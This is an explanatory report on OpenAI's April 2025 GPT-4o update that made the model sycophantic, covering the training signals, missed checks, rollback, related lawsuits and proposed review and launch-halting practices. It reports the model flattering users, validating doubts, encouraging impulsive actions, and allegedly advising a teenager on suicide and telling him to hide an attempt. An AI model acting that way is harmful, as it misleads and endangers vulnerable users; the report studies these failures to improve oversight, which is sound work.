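GPT-4o became the main model behind ChatGPT in May 2024, and OpenAI adjusted it every few months. The update that reached users on 24 and 25 April 2025 made it noticeably more sycophantic, or more inclined to flatter and agree. A week later, OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

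OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers to prompts and adjusting the models to produce more answers that score well. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. For this update, engineers added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early view was that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked good separately, had together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

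The update then went through four kinds of checks. Automated tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good. Safety tests focused on misuse but also covered questions about suicide and health. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some of the experienced staff who try out each model by hand said it "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and style. The company had no test for sycophancy, although it had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on emotional reliance.

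OpenAI gave the numbers more weight than the testers' unease, and later wrote that this "was the wrong call." By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed its system prompt late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

### What the lawsuits allege and what is established

Most of that account comes from OpenAI and damages the company's reputation, so what it includes is probably reliable. It does not mention any specific person harmed by the update, or any search for one.

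Lawsuits make much broader claims. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI and Altman that August. They allege that over months of conversation GPT-4o gave their son advice on ending his life and told him not to tell them about an earlier attempt (Fortune, 2025). Seven more suits, filed in November on behalf of six adults and a teenager, allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025). By December 2026 a judge in San Francisco was handling 33 coordinated cases. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, which would exempt the company from the stricter rules on faulty products. No court has yet decided whether the chatbot caused any of these deaths.

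The dates of the best-known cases do not fit the idea that the April update was to blame. Adam Raine died on 11 April, two weeks before OpenAI released the update. According to the complaint published by Tech Justice Law Project (2025), ChatGPT drew Allan Brooks, a Canadian businessman, into delusions in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn the update. Mathias Habib died a year later.

This does not clear GPT-4o. The update strengthened a tendency that OpenAI had already discussed, and OpenAI then went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o. If the families are right, the fault existed before April and remained after the update was withdrawn, so a review of only the few days the update was live would have missed most of it. AECL made that mistake with the Therac-25 when it settled on a faulty switch as the cause.

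### Reviewing the decision to launch

An M&M-style review of the update would have a fixed trigger, such as the withdrawal of any release. It could follow the Mayo Clinic doctors' format, with a board of engineers, testers and people from outside the product team. OpenAI's published review of the update already covers much of what the board would discuss. It explains why a bad decision looked reasonable at the time, which OpenAI's 2026 report on the Hugging Face break-in does not.

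A closer review would examine what the testers said, whom they told, and whether the form they filled in let them call for a stop. It would also examine whether the launch had a deadline and what consequences a person would have faced for requesting a delay. Like an after-action review, it would include earlier updates that went well. OpenAI had released five major updates since the model's launch. If testers had called all of them slightly off, the remark meant little, but if they had said it only of this one, it was a strong warning.

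The board would then sort the remedies by strength. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch. These are strong remedies, comparable to a needle that won't fit the wrong syringe, as long as nobody can quietly skip the tests. Its promises to value hands-on testing more and to communicate better are weaker, closer to reminders. The published review lists no owner or deadline for any of these remedies, though OpenAI may have set them internally.

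To decide whether anyone deserved discipline, managers could apply the just culture test to each decision separately. The engineers who added the thumbs-up signal made a change that usually helps, and most of their peers would have done the same. The testers did their job. The missing test for sycophancy was a latent condition with no single culprit, unless someone had asked for the test and a manager had refused in order to save time.

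That leaves the decision to launch, which somebody made on purpose after hearing a warning. For the substitution test, managers could show the same test results and comments to colleagues who didn't know the outcome, and ask whether they would launch. Many might well say yes. Interconnects, a newsletter by an AI researcher, points out that odd models are common during development, that it is hard to tell what is wrong with them, and that relying on impressions of a model feels risky. Trusting numbers over people had probably become a habit, which would make the decision at-risk behaviour that calls for coaching. It would be reckless only if the person knew of a serious danger to users and ignored it. The families' lawyers allege that there were such warnings about GPT-4o's original release, and internal documents may show whether they are right.

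The same decision would be harder to excuse today, because OpenAI has since promised in writing to block launches on this kind of evidence.

### Who gets support and who tells the users

Support would go first to the people closest to the decision: whoever approved the launch, the engineers whose signal caused part of the trouble, and the staff who spent that weekend undoing it. Missouri's three tiers of support would be a reasonable model for them. But the testers had been right and the company had overruled them, so kindness would help them less than hearing from a senior person what had happened to their warning.

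Peer support is harder to time than in a hospital. Few engineers would have been very distressed in April 2025 about a chatbot that flattered people too much, but some may have felt much worse in August, when the Raines sued. Peers would need to make contact again whenever a death or lawsuit involved a model that a team had worked on. They should discuss only how people feel, since the company's lawyers will not want new accounts of the facts.

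OpenAI quickly told the public about the update. Some of its staff also spoke individually, including Joanne Jang, then head of model behaviour, who told Reddit users that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" in using feedback, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. But a person in crisis is unlikely to read a company blog, and OpenAI had not announced the update beforehand, so users whose chatbot suddenly agreed with everything had no reason to suspect a fault. The company could have shown a notice in ChatGPT to everyone who had used that version, explaining in plain words what the chatbot might have done and where to find help. Searching private conversations for people in danger would have reached them more directly, but it would have intruded considerably on users' privacy.

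When someone says a chatbot harmed them, the company should do more than send a notice. Good Morning America reported that Jacob Irwin, a Wisconsin man with no previous diagnosis of mental illness, alleges that ChatGPT fed delusions that put him in hospital for more than 60 days. A named senior person, advised by a clinician, could tell someone like him what the company knows, admit what it doesn't, and follow up when it learns more. Engineers should be free to take part if they and the person both want it, but nobody should order them to.

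Lawyers would probably advise against all of this. In one week of October 2026, eight state attorneys general and several private plaintiffs filed new complaints against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Michigan's hospitals could show that openness had not increased their lawsuits, but an AI company has no such record.

### Giving someone the power to stop a release

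OpenAI's testers could raise a concern but could not stop the launch. The Challenger engineers were in the same position. A few repeatedly warned against launching in the cold, but managers at NASA and the contractor went ahead. Kroll and colleagues argue that a warning makes a difference only if the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat it as decisive.

An official sceptic needs access to the evidence, protection from reprisals and some real power over the outcome. Appointing one is not enough, because experiments on group decisions have found that a devil's advocate has little effect when colleagues know the person is playing a part.

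A company can get around a firm threshold by changing the test. Risk staff at Silicon Valley Bank found in a stress test that rising interest rates would hurt the bank badly, and they responded by changing the model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, losses tied to rising rates set off the run that destroyed the bank. An AI company that failed its own sycophancy test could just as easily rewrite the test, so someone outside the product team should have to approve any change to it.

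The table sets out how a company might adapt six practices, and how an outsider could tell a working practice from a show.

| Practice | Evidence elsewhere | What must change for an AI company | How it could fail or become a show | How to tell whether it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparatory training | Short courses raise knowledge and confidence, but no study followed people until they made an error | Use AI cases such as the GPT-4o launch, add premortems, and train managers as well as engineers | Staff click through a yearly online module | Train teams in random order and compare how often they raise concerns and ask for help |
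| Near-miss reports to a neutral body | Pilots sent thousands of reports a year once NASA received them, but nobody has isolated the effect on deaths | Create an outside body with legal protection for people's accounts, and accept reports from contractors | Companies use it to hide documents, or reports pile up unread | Check a random sample of logs for incidents nobody reported, and count the warnings that led another company to change something |
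| Case review | Reviews combined with training reduced some harms in two maternity trials | Trigger reviews for harm to users as well as outages, and include some launches that went well | Lawyers control what people say, or the only result is a reminder to take care | Count the remedies that staff complete within a year, and how many change the software or the launch rules |
| Peer support | Clinicians want it, but the one randomised trial found no difference in recovery | Contact people again when a death or lawsuit comes to light, and include testers and contractors | The company offers a sympathetic chat instead of acting on a warning | Assign teams at random and compare distress, sick leave and departures |
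| Disclosure to those harmed | Lawsuits against Michigan's hospitals fell, but the study had no comparison hospital | Notify everyone who used a faulty version, and give families a named senior contact | The company publishes a general apology and tells the families nothing | Ask users and families what they learned, how soon, and whether it later proved true |
| Authority to halt a release | Error budgets delay launches at Google, and the Challenger engineers lacked such power, but no trial has tested it | Write the stopping rules before testing, give the power to someone outside the product team, and publish any override | Nobody ever uses the power, or managers move the threshold | Count delays and overrides, and compare how flagged and unflagged releases turned out |
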